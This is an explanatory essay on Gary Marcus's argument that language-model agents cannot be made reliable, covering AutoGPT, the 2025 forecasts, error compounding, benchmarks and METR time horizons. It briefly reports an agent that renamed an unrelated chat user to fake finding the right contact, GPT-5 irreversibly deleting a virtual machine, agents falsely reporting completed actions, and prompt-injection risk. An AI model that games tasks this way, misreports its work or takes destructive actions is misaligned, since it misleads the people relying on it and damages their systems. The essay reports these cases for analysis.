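# Gary Marcus's objection to AI agents built on language models, from AutoGPT to the "year of agents"

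## AutoGPT and the forecasts for the "year of agents"

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought, and a persistent critic of the AI industry. Most of his criticism concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is trained to continue text, and it produces its output by sampling from probabilities, so the same request may succeed on one try and fail on the next. Since 2023 developers have been turning these models into AI agents, systems in which an LLM chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal that a user has set. An agent should be able to book a flight, for example, rather than only answer questions about flights. Marcus objects that nobody can trust such a system with real work, because any step may go wrong and the errors add up.

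The heads of several AI companies expected agents to start doing useful work in 2025, while Marcus expected hype and unreliable products. Both sides made their forecasts publicly, most of them in January 2025, and much of the later dispute is about how they were worded. The background to the dispute is AutoGPT, a program from two years earlier.

### How AutoGPT worked

Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, launched AutoGPT in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. VentureBeat described it as a Python program that had internet access and short-term and long-term memory, and that called GPT-4 in loops so that no human had to prompt every action. AutoGPT was what engineers now call a harness, which is ordinary software that runs an existing LLM in a loop, gives it tools and checks or limits its actions.

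Suppose a user asked for a seven-day meal plan. The harness put that goal into a prompt and asked GPT-4 for a to-do list, which might start with researching healthy meals and then planning the week. GPT-4 picked a task and named a tool for it, such as a web search. Since the model could only write text, the harness ran the search, saved the results and pasted them into a new prompt. GPT-4 read them, revised the list and chose the next action, and the process repeated. The user wrote only the first prompt, and the model's own output supplied most of the others.

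Zvi Mowshowitz's April 2023 blog post *On AutoGPT* compared this to a function in a computer program that calls itself. The system keeps splitting a task into smaller pieces until the model can do each one directly. On this view, an agent can only do tasks whose pieces it can complete reliably, and better models would let it take on bigger pieces.

AutoGPT soon became the top project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Much of the attention went to the idea of handing a whole job to a program. Fortune (2023) said that BabyAGI, a similar program by the developer Yohei Nakajima, turned a model that normally just outputs words into an assistant that could act across the internet, for instance by planning and running a campaign to gain Twitter followers. *Hype grows over “autonomous” AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (2023), a news report of 14 April, was less enthusiastic. It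 described both programs as experimental, called such efforts "homebrew scripts" and noted that much of the excitement came from people who promote AI projects relentlessly. O’Dell (2023), in *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, wrote that ChatGPT resembled a glorified web search, while using an autonomous agent was more like dealing with another person.

Mowshowitz said AutoGPT had accomplished "nothing, absolutely nothing", but then conceded that some people found it useful for market research, and faster at that than the usual ways of using GPT-4. Most of the other successes he found were things GPT-4 could already do, with the agent saving the user a few prompts. The program drifted off task, left work half-finished and got stuck in loops, so someone had to monitor it.

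AutoGPT's design made such failures worse. GPT-4 was prone to hallucination, presenting false statements as fact, and an invented result could go into the memory the model used to write its next step. Each pass through the loop was also a paid call to OpenAI's model, so a program repeating the same steps kept spending its user's money.

Mowshowitz expected people to fix the loops easily and reduce the distraction at least somewhat, and he thought the next generation of models would make agents much more robust. For the near term, he predicted that it would be fair to call agents "overhyped", and that the ones people really used would be limited to bounded tasks and a known set of tricks, with plenty of manual checking. He also expected trouble from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

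### Marcus on AutoGPT in 2023

Marcus treated AutoGPT mainly as a danger. In his April 2023 TED talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) warned about untrustworthy technology spreading through daily life and called for a global non-profit body to regulate AI. He discussed AutoGPT briefly and, according to Video Highlight's summary, *The Urgent Risks of Runaway AI*, worried that it let one AI system control another, which might help scam artists target millions of people.

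He returned to the subject on 16 May 2023, when he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In the text that TIME published, Marcus listed what worried him about AutoGPT: direct access to the internet, the ability to write source code and greater powers of automation. He warned that the security consequences might be "drastic and difficult to predict", and he expected criminals to use the technology to create "counterfeit people". His history was slightly wrong, because he traced AutoGPT to the ChatGPT plugins, which he dated to a month after GPT-4. Richards's program was already out by then and used GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface.

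All of this assumes that the tool works or soon will. Marcus was speaking of the harm the technology might well do in the future and what criminals were going to make with it. Mowshowitz had also put the danger in the future. His April 2023 post mentioned ChaosGPT, an agent whose user had told it to cause mayhem and destroy the human race, but he judged AutoGPT harmless for the time being.

Marcus had also expressed doubts about usefulness, though about other products. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) recalled his November 2022 forecast that LLMs would not quickly and markedly improve commercial agents like Amazon's Alexa. His full argument about errors over many steps is documented later, in his 2025 essays, by which time large companies were selling their own agents.

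### What the companies forecast for 2025

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in remarks reported by TelecomTalk that the company had started talking about the "year of agents" in the third or fourth quarter of 2024 and that the whole industry had since taken up the term. She meant AI that can "go out and do work independently for you", and she pointed to existing products, including Deep Research, which compiles research reports, and Operator, which carries out tasks on websites. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also called 2025 the year of AI agents (Fortune, 2025). It is hard to see what would have proved the slogan wrong, though some executives went further.

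The best-known forecast comes from a blog post of 6 January 2025, *Reflections*, in which Altman (2025) wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025, and that they might make a real difference to what companies produce. The forecast has a clear deadline, the end of 2025, but it is weaker than its reputation. Altman wrote "may", and the first agents could be only a handful. The part about companies' output is more demanding, but the "may" covers that as well. Newspapers dropped the hedge almost at once. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) opened the next day with the news that agents "will" join the workforce. Altman may have encouraged this reading, since his previous sentence said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

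Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was more definite. In a Financial Times interview that January, quoted in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025), he said he thought 2025 was going to be the year when AI could do what "a PhD student or an early degree professional in a field" can do. Marcus counts this among the promises made for agents. But in the quoted sentence Amodei predicted only an ability, without mentioning agents or how often the AI would have to get things right, and a system can be able to do expert work without doing it dependably.

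At Davos on 21 January 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you" (Axios, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says*, 2025). His examples were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and he added that OpenAI would be able to do this, "no question". His forecast was easier to check than Altman's, because a member of the public could test it in an evening.

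Other forecasts were about programmers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI able to work as a mid-level software engineer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) cited the remark in a May article about threatened office jobs. Amodei made a bolder claim in March at an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts by many people, records his forecast that in three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". That sets a deadline between June and September 2025. The quoted version doesn't specify whose code Amodei meant or how to count it. A model that drafts 90 percent of the code while a programmer directs and corrects it also falls short of an agent that takes over the job.

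Two further forecasts in Taylor's collection run into 2026. Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for certain projects inside Meta, and said he did not mean autocomplete. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Taylor's wording of Schrittwieser's forecast does not include a success rate.

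### What Marcus forecast

Marcus published his list of 25 predictions on 1 January 2025 and contrasted it with Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of the year. He sorted the predictions by confidence and put the one about agents in the highest group. He wrote that companies and commentators would hype agents endlessly throughout 2025, but that the agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases".

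Marcus did not say what success rate would count as reliable, or how broad a use could be and still count as narrow. He was more exact elsewhere on the same list, predicting that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet he had just made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce. With medium confidence, he expected companies to remain tentative about putting AI into full-scale use. With low confidence, he suggested that new models might become quite good at tasks for which developers can create high-quality synthetic data, meaning training examples made by machine, while improving only incrementally elsewhere. He named no field, but programming is an obvious candidate because a computer can run a generated program and test whether it works.

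About two weeks later, Marcus (2025) made a longer-range forecast. He wrote it the day after OpenAI released "tasks", a feature for scheduling ChatGPT's actions, which dates the post to about 15 January. He agreed with the enthusiasts that in the long run everyone would have agents, companies would have "armies of them", and agents would be worth trillions because they would do a huge fraction of all human knowledge work. But he wrote that this would not happen in 2025 or in either of the next two years, and "probably not this decade, except in narrow use cases".

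The sentence with the dates refers to the world Marcus had just described, with agents for everybody and armies of them in companies, so an agent that did one kind of work well in 2026 would not contradict it. People often take it as a forecast that dependable agents would not arrive before 2028, which is a fair reading of the post as a whole. His specific predictions about reliability were for 2025. He said that the year would bring only demos, that they would not work all that reliably, and that many more reports of brittle agents would follow. He based this partly on hallucination, for which he saw no principled remedy.

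Some of the rival forecasts could therefore come true together. If a few companies used agents for a limited range of jobs in 2025 and got noticeably more done, Altman would be right, and Marcus's forecast could still hold because he made an exception for narrow uses. Weil's forecast is harder to reconcile with Marcus's. An assistant that handles forms and reservations on whatever website the user needs is not obviously a narrow product, and Marcus doubted in the January post that even scheduling would work reliably.

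With five months of 2025 left, Marcus still expected agents to eventually become one of the greatest time-savers in history, with trillions of dollars to be made, but he seriously doubted that LLMs would ever be their foundation. He could not see how agents would succeed without a deeper use of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or program code.

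## Marcus's argument that language-model agents cannot be reliable

Marcus gave the fullest version of his argument in the summer of 2025, in an essay that called AI agents mostly a dud so far. He accepted that the big companies had released agents, as promised, but he knew of none that was reliable outside very narrow uses. He thought this should surprise nobody, because the fault lay in the LLMs. He did not number his premises, but they come to this:

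1. "Mimicry" drives LLMs and the agents built on them. They copy the kinds of words people use when doing a task, without "deep understanding" of what they are doing.
2. Mimicry sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. When it doesn't, the result is a hallucination or a "boneheaded" reasoning error.
3. Tasks for agents often have many steps. In a fundamentally unreliable system that means "multiple chances for error", and sooner or later the errors catch up.
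4. An agent acts on a user's behalf, so its errors can do damage, and sometimes they lead to catastrophe.
5. LLMs are therefore the wrong foundation for agents.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had used the term "deep understanding" since 2019. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) described it as the capacity to look at any scenario and answer the questions a journalist might ask, such as who did what, and why. To show what happens without it, he gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a text about someone who had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaners and not yet collected them, and asked where the clothes were. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house", which names a place but doesn't follow from what the text said about the clothes. In the 2025 essay, he explains agents' blunders the same way, writing that agents have no concept of what it means to delete a database.

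This view goes back to a 1998 experiment in which Marcus trained small neural networks to repeat any binary number, but showed them only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks could repeat some new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Given 1111, such a network typically returns 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. Marcus concluded, as he told Communications of the ACM, that these tools interpolate well but extrapolate badly. If that holds for LLMs, an agent will do well on familiar jobs and fail unpredictably on unusual ones. But both demonstrations used systems far weaker than the models in current agents, so they illustrate the premise about mimicry without proving it for those models.

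In January 2025 Marcus wrote that an agent would need common sense, sound reasoning, a tight grounding in reality and enough understanding of other minds to infer what the user intends. Later tests partly support this list. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 150 workplace tasks. Weaker models failed at basic tool use and planning, while poor common-sense reasoning limited the strongest ones. The best model failed about 40% of the tasks.

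Marcus thought developers would have to solve hallucination first, but one form of it, falsely reporting that an action was completed, now looks like a minor cause of failure. *Claw-Eval* (2026) examined 100 failed attempts and found that such reports made up only 2.5% of the failures it classified. Agents more often called the right tool with the wrong details or mishandled what the tool returned.

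### How errors add up over many steps

Marcus gives no formula for his point about multiple steps, so the arithmetic here is a reconstruction. Let *p* be the step reliability, the probability that the agent gets one step right, and let *n* be the number of steps. The calculation assumes that steps are independent, so an error at one doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that nobody, including the agent, corrects errors. The probability that the whole task succeeds is then *p*ⁿ.

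| Step reliability | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time. To finish 90% of 100-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right, or make about one error in a thousand steps.

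People who build agents use the same reasoning. *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025), which Marcus cites, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comparing the problem to compound interest. Hassabis said that with a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps, the chance of a correct answer would be "random". By the formula, the chance would be far lower, at less than one in a billion billion.

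Real agents break both assumptions. Suppose that an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks, which are easy, and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes about 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because the errors are concentrated in the hard half. Dependence between errors can also lower the success rate, if one mistake leads to others. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes can do much better than *p*ⁿ, and proponents of agents rely heavily on this in their reply to Marcus.

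### Penrose's bookkeeping test

As evidence that errors compound, Marcus cited a test by Penrose, a New York company. The task was somewhat larger than the basic tracking of account balances he described. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), Penrose took one year of financial data from a real software business with millions of dollars in revenue and had popular models close its books. Closing the books means settling and checking the accounts for each month. A human accountant's figures served as the baseline.

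After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The errors grew faster than if a model had added a new 1% error in the same direction every month, which would have left it only about 12 or 13% off by the end of the year.

The explanation in Public Accountant fits Marcus's argument well. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had made sense of the source data, and then had trouble correcting the entries. Once the books contained errors, the models stopped trying to fix them and introduced more. The books got worse as the work went on, although *p*ⁿ does not describe the test, because the errors were clearly not independent.

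Still, Penrose used the accounts of only one business and tested only models available in 2025. Marcus acknowledged that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had not come out when Penrose ran the test, but doubted it would have done very differently.

A newer and broader accounting test also produced low scores. For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had accountants write 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, and ran nine models on each task eight times. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right in all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% entirely right in at least one. In the low-scoring attempts that Benchek and colleagues examined from the three best models, reasoning errors accounted for 59 to 79% of the failures. The companies, tasks and grading all differ from Penrose's, so comparing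 the two sets of scores can't measure progress since 2025, but the newer scores show that accounting still could not be automated dependably in July 2026.

### TheAgentCompany

Marcus also cited *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere that simulated a small software firm with internal websites for code, documents, project plans and chat. Its 175 tasks covered programming, management, finance and other office work, and an LLM played the colleagues whom an agent might have to ask for information. A program, sometimes helped by an LLM, checked the milestones in each task, and an agent completed the task only by passing every one.

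The best agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. It averaged about 27 steps and more than $4 per task. Marcus, relying on an article in Futurism, wrote that failure rates reached 70% on some tasks. This understates the result, because the best agent failed 70% of all the tasks, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o failed more than 91%.

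By the formula, 30.3% success over 27 steps implies a step reliability of about 96%. But many of the failures that Xu and colleagues describe look more like obstacles an agent couldn't get past than random slips. One agent never managed to close a welcome pop-up on the document site. Another couldn't find the right person to question in the chat program, so it renamed a different user to match. Agents also did better at programming than at office chores that most people would find easier. The researchers suspect that this is because AI developers concentrate on coding and have plenty of public code to train on, while companies keep their administrative records private. The test, which has no human baseline, shows that agents were unreliable in 2025, but not that the number of steps was the reason.

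Scores on these tasks had risen by October 2025. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapted all 175 tasks so that agents could operate the firm's software directly instead of through a web browser. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 40.0% with a browser and 42.3% when it searched for the software tools itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 completed 48.0% when the researchers gave it the tools it needed. Both models have since had several successors.

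Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also wrote seven harder tasks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, such as repairing a broken application. No model solved more than one. During these tests, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and could not undo the deletion, which is the kind of damage Marcus had in mind. He also argued that agents' shallow understanding makes them easy for attackers to manipulate.

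### The remedy: neurosymbolic AI with world models

Marcus thinks reliable agents could come before AGI, but that they need what he called "robust" AI in 2020, a system that people can count on, as they would an ordinary adult, to apply what it knows to a wide range of problems. He proposed four steps towards it. Developers would start with a neurosymbolic design, then add a large store of knowledge, including knowledge of causes, then the ability to reason with it, and finally "cognitive models", which he now usually calls world models.

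A world model is an explicit, up-to-date record of what exists and what state it is in. Marcus compares it to a video game, where the program stores each character's position, health and possessions, updates them after every move and uses them to work out what happens next. A bookkeeping agent with a world model might use a neural network to read an invoice, but it would keep a separate list of paid and unpaid bills and follow a fixed rule against paying any bill twice. In 2020 Marcus called the need for such models his strongest claim. Without them, he wrote, AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but failing when circumstances differ from the training data.

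Explicit methods clearly help with some problems. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus returns to a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Apple gave LLMs the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. The models could solve it with a few disks but failed with more. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, yet a short conventional program solves the puzzle every time. Digits, which sells accounting software, reported a similar result in a comparison described by Public Accountant. No general-purpose LLM correctly categorized more than 70% of real business transactions, while Digits' own system, which blocked categories that a client didn't use, did better.

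But ordinary program code around a model does not always help much. Benchek and colleagues also tried an accounting harness that checked the details of each action before running it and blocked repeated actions. It raised scores by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Marcus could answer that such a harness supplies none of the knowledge or world models he asks for.

Other researchers reject the whole approach. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argues that general methods that take advantage of more computing power have always beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. Scientific American quoted him as saying that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". It also reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considers neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way neural networks learn. In the 2020 paper, Marcus had already replied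 that Sutton's examples come from closed problems such as board games, while common sense has to deal with an open-ended world.

Marcus's proposal is also loosely specified. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" with many ways of combining its components. Neither Penrose nor Xu and colleagues tested an agent with the world models he wants, so their results cannot show that such an agent would have done better.

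### Unreliable agents and unsuitable foundations

Marcus claims in his essay that current agents are unreliable. He also makes a stronger claim, that LLMs can never be the foundation for reliable agents, but he words it as a serious doubt rather than a certainty.

The evidence supports the weaker claim for 2025, but for 2026 the answer depends on the kind of work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), an October test of sixteen systems on 555 tasks in business software, found success rates between 64.3% and 83.6% when agents had to get the right result and follow the rules. In *Claw-Eval*, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of general tasks at least once in three attempts but only 75.2% all three times. The gap was 16 points, compared with 10 for the earlier Opus 4.6, although the newer model also solved more tasks all three times. A user who needs the job done every time would still have to check the work.

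Agents do much better on simpler office tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) retested agents on 690 tasks involving email, calendars and customer records. GPT-4 had completed 43% of them in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%. The share of tasks in which the agent did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% to 1.9%. These figures make the newer models look somewhat better than they are. The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so models may have seen them in training, and the simulated inbox is much tidier than a real one. Styles and Miller had also corrected unfair tasks, which alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% when they ran it again. They conclude that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways, but by their own figures Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks and did harm in about 13 of those.

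The failures in these tests show that agents were unreliable in 2025, but they cannot establish a permanent limit. For that, Marcus would also have to show that better LLMs will not bring the error rate down far enough. As some support, he cited a report in The Information that GPT-5 would be a smaller advance over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. But smaller advances can still matter a great deal. By the formula, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The WorkBench results also count against a permanent limit, at least for routine office work, because Fable 5 ran in a plain loop with a set of tools and no separate world model.

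It is also unclear what counts as an agent built on an LLM. In April 2026 Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, classed Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code as neurosymbolic, partly because its harness contains a large block of fixed if-then rules. He added that trustworthy AI would still need the other three steps from his 2020 paper. If rules in a harness are enough to make an agent neurosymbolic, almost any successful agent could support his view, since even AutoGPT was an ordinary program running GPT-4 in a loop. The stronger claim is easier to test if "neurosymbolic" means the full 2020 design, because a dependable agent without explicit world models would then disprove it.

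## The reply from proponents of agents, and Marcus's answer

The calculation behind Marcus's argument assumes that nobody corrects errors. Proponents reply that a good agent does correct them. It runs the program it has just written, reads the error message and tries again, so only the errors left in the finished work matter. Without corrections, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If checks catch and fix nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting mistake, and the agent finishes the task about 90% of the time.

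Even with checks of that quality, the problem returns on longer tasks. Over 1,000 steps, the same agent's success rate falls back to 37%, and to reach 90% it would need checks that catch 99 of every 100 errors. Some errors also can't be undone. After GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine in the Azure tests, a check could only have reported the loss.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from an AI safety organisation, explains when agents repair their own errors well. The agent first writes a set of tests for the program it has to build, then keeps changing the program until it passes. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one bad test does not spoil the result. This works only if the tests are easy to write and run, and the agent must be able to tell from a failure what to fix. On other kinds of work, agents make poor judgments and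 have trouble recognizing them. An agent that could always notice and recover from its errors could complete tasks of any length.

### Experiments on long chains of steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from the uncorrected calculation and solved it for task length. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of finishing without an error falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. This improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long, so tests made up of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

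They then measured how long models could keep doing a very simple job correctly. Each model had a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The job needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning first, within 15 turns even the best openly available model in this experiment had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

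The errors also depended on one another. Sinha and colleagues varied the number of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, and the models made more mistakes when the record contained more. Larger models had the same weakness. Something similar may have happened in Penrose's bookkeeping test, where the books got worse once they contained errors. But Sinha and colleagues found that the effect disappeared in models trained to reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. With such reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

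This is good evidence that compounding error is not a fixed property of LLMs. It is weaker evidence about agents, because adding numbers involves few of the choices that real work does. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient, and they found that telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a harness called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. At each step, MAKER sampled several answers from a language model, discarded those that looked suspect and chose among the rest by vote. Most steps needed only the first few votes, so the extra rounds for difficult steps added little to the cost.

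Voting works well when errors are independent. Suppose a model gives the wrong move 1% of the time and the first move to collect three votes wins. A wrong move will then win in only about one step in 100,000. That would still leave around ten errors in a million steps, so the real system had to do better than that. Voting does not help when the model makes the same mistake every time, and it needs answers that are easy to compare. The Tower of Hanoi has a known procedure that determines every move, whereas an agent closing a company's books often has to work out what the next step is.

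### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of agents on more realistic tasks is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers first record how long people with relevant expertise take to do the tasks, which are mostly in software. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of ten hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the agent takes.

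In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, as proponents of error correction would expect. By the beginning of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) put the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Models did worse when the work called for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated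 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could put every horizon off by more than a factor of two in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks may also make agents look more capable than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from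 METR's chart with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google, and found them 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate.

### Ord's half-life model

A 50% success rate is far from what Marcus means by reliable. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord considered what METR's figures might imply for stricter standards. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

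The length of the longest task that such an agent completes with probability *q* is its half-life times ln(*q*)/ln(0.5). For 99% the multiplier is about 1/70. The middle column below applies this to an agent with a 10-hour half-life. The right-hand column assumes a failure rate that falls as the task goes on, a possibility Ord considered later.

| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate |
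|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

So an enthusiast who says an agent can do ten-hour jobs and a critic who would not trust it with a ten-minute one may both be right. But Ord's model does not imply a permanent limit on agents, because the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon and is about six doublings behind. That is a delay of around three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, and less than two years if they double every 3.6 months.

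A constant failure rate fitted the data well, which Ord took as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. After Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that failure rates fall during a task. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks, and worse on short ones. The right-hand column uses a typical value from Hamilton's fits. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's, which is why Ord called such horizons "deeply uncertain".

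*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a later paper, undermines the evidence for a falling failure rate. Zhao points out that METR's curve compares different tasks, never the same task at several lengths. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. The long tasks that an agent completes will tend to be those that are easier per minute, so the failure rate appears to fall with length even if it is constant within every task.

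Repeated attempts at one task are more informative. If the failure rate within each task is constant, an agent should succeed twice on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. In METR's older data, the five strongest models succeeded twice on a one-hour task more often than that, typically about as often as they succeeded once on a 1.3-hour task. Doubling the length of a task therefore reduced success more than it would at a constant failure rate.

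Zhao's result could mean that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on, which would support Marcus, or only that long tasks are harder for AI than the time they take people would suggest. The calculation also depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In METR's newer data, the result held for most of the strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human completion times.

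### Long jobs that agents have completed

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

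The 14 matter to a user who can recognize a good result and throw away the bad ones, but someone who has to rely on every attempt can count on only the four. In March, Cotra guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure them. November's figure of about a work week is short of that guess but well above her January forecast.

She also noted that agents had written a C compiler (a program that translates code into computer instructions), a job that would take a person weeks or months. Such a job has an exact specification, and a computer can test the result. Redwood Research estimated that the 50% horizon on software tasks of this kind was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The estimate for 90% reliability was much lower, closer to hours or days than months.

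The same post describes two very large software projects in which agents, after an hour or two of written guidance, did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was low quality, and the agents tended to stop too early and needed reminders about their priorities, but continued testing kept these lapses from ruining the projects. On a research task that depended more on good ideas, agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress.

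Mathematics has the strictest checks. A proof checker is an ordinary program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If an agent writes an invalid step, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again, so mistakes delay the proof but don't end up in it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but they don't have to rely on the agents' own reports of their work.

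The long software projects are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors must eventually cause any agent built on an LLM to fail. They don't show that agents would do as well in jobs whose results a computer can't check.

### Marcus on Claude Code

Another complaint was that Marcus judged the technology by old models. Early in 2025 he put a series of questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, and published its mistakes. When he asked for a table of the US states, it left some out. A critic gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model available for $20 a month, and got all 50. The critic added that later models had solved most of the problems Marcus had used to criticize GPT-2 and GPT-3. This is a fair objection to treating any particular mistake as permanent, but the questions tested a chatbot rather than an agent, and the critic agreed with Marcus that agents were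 not yet working well.

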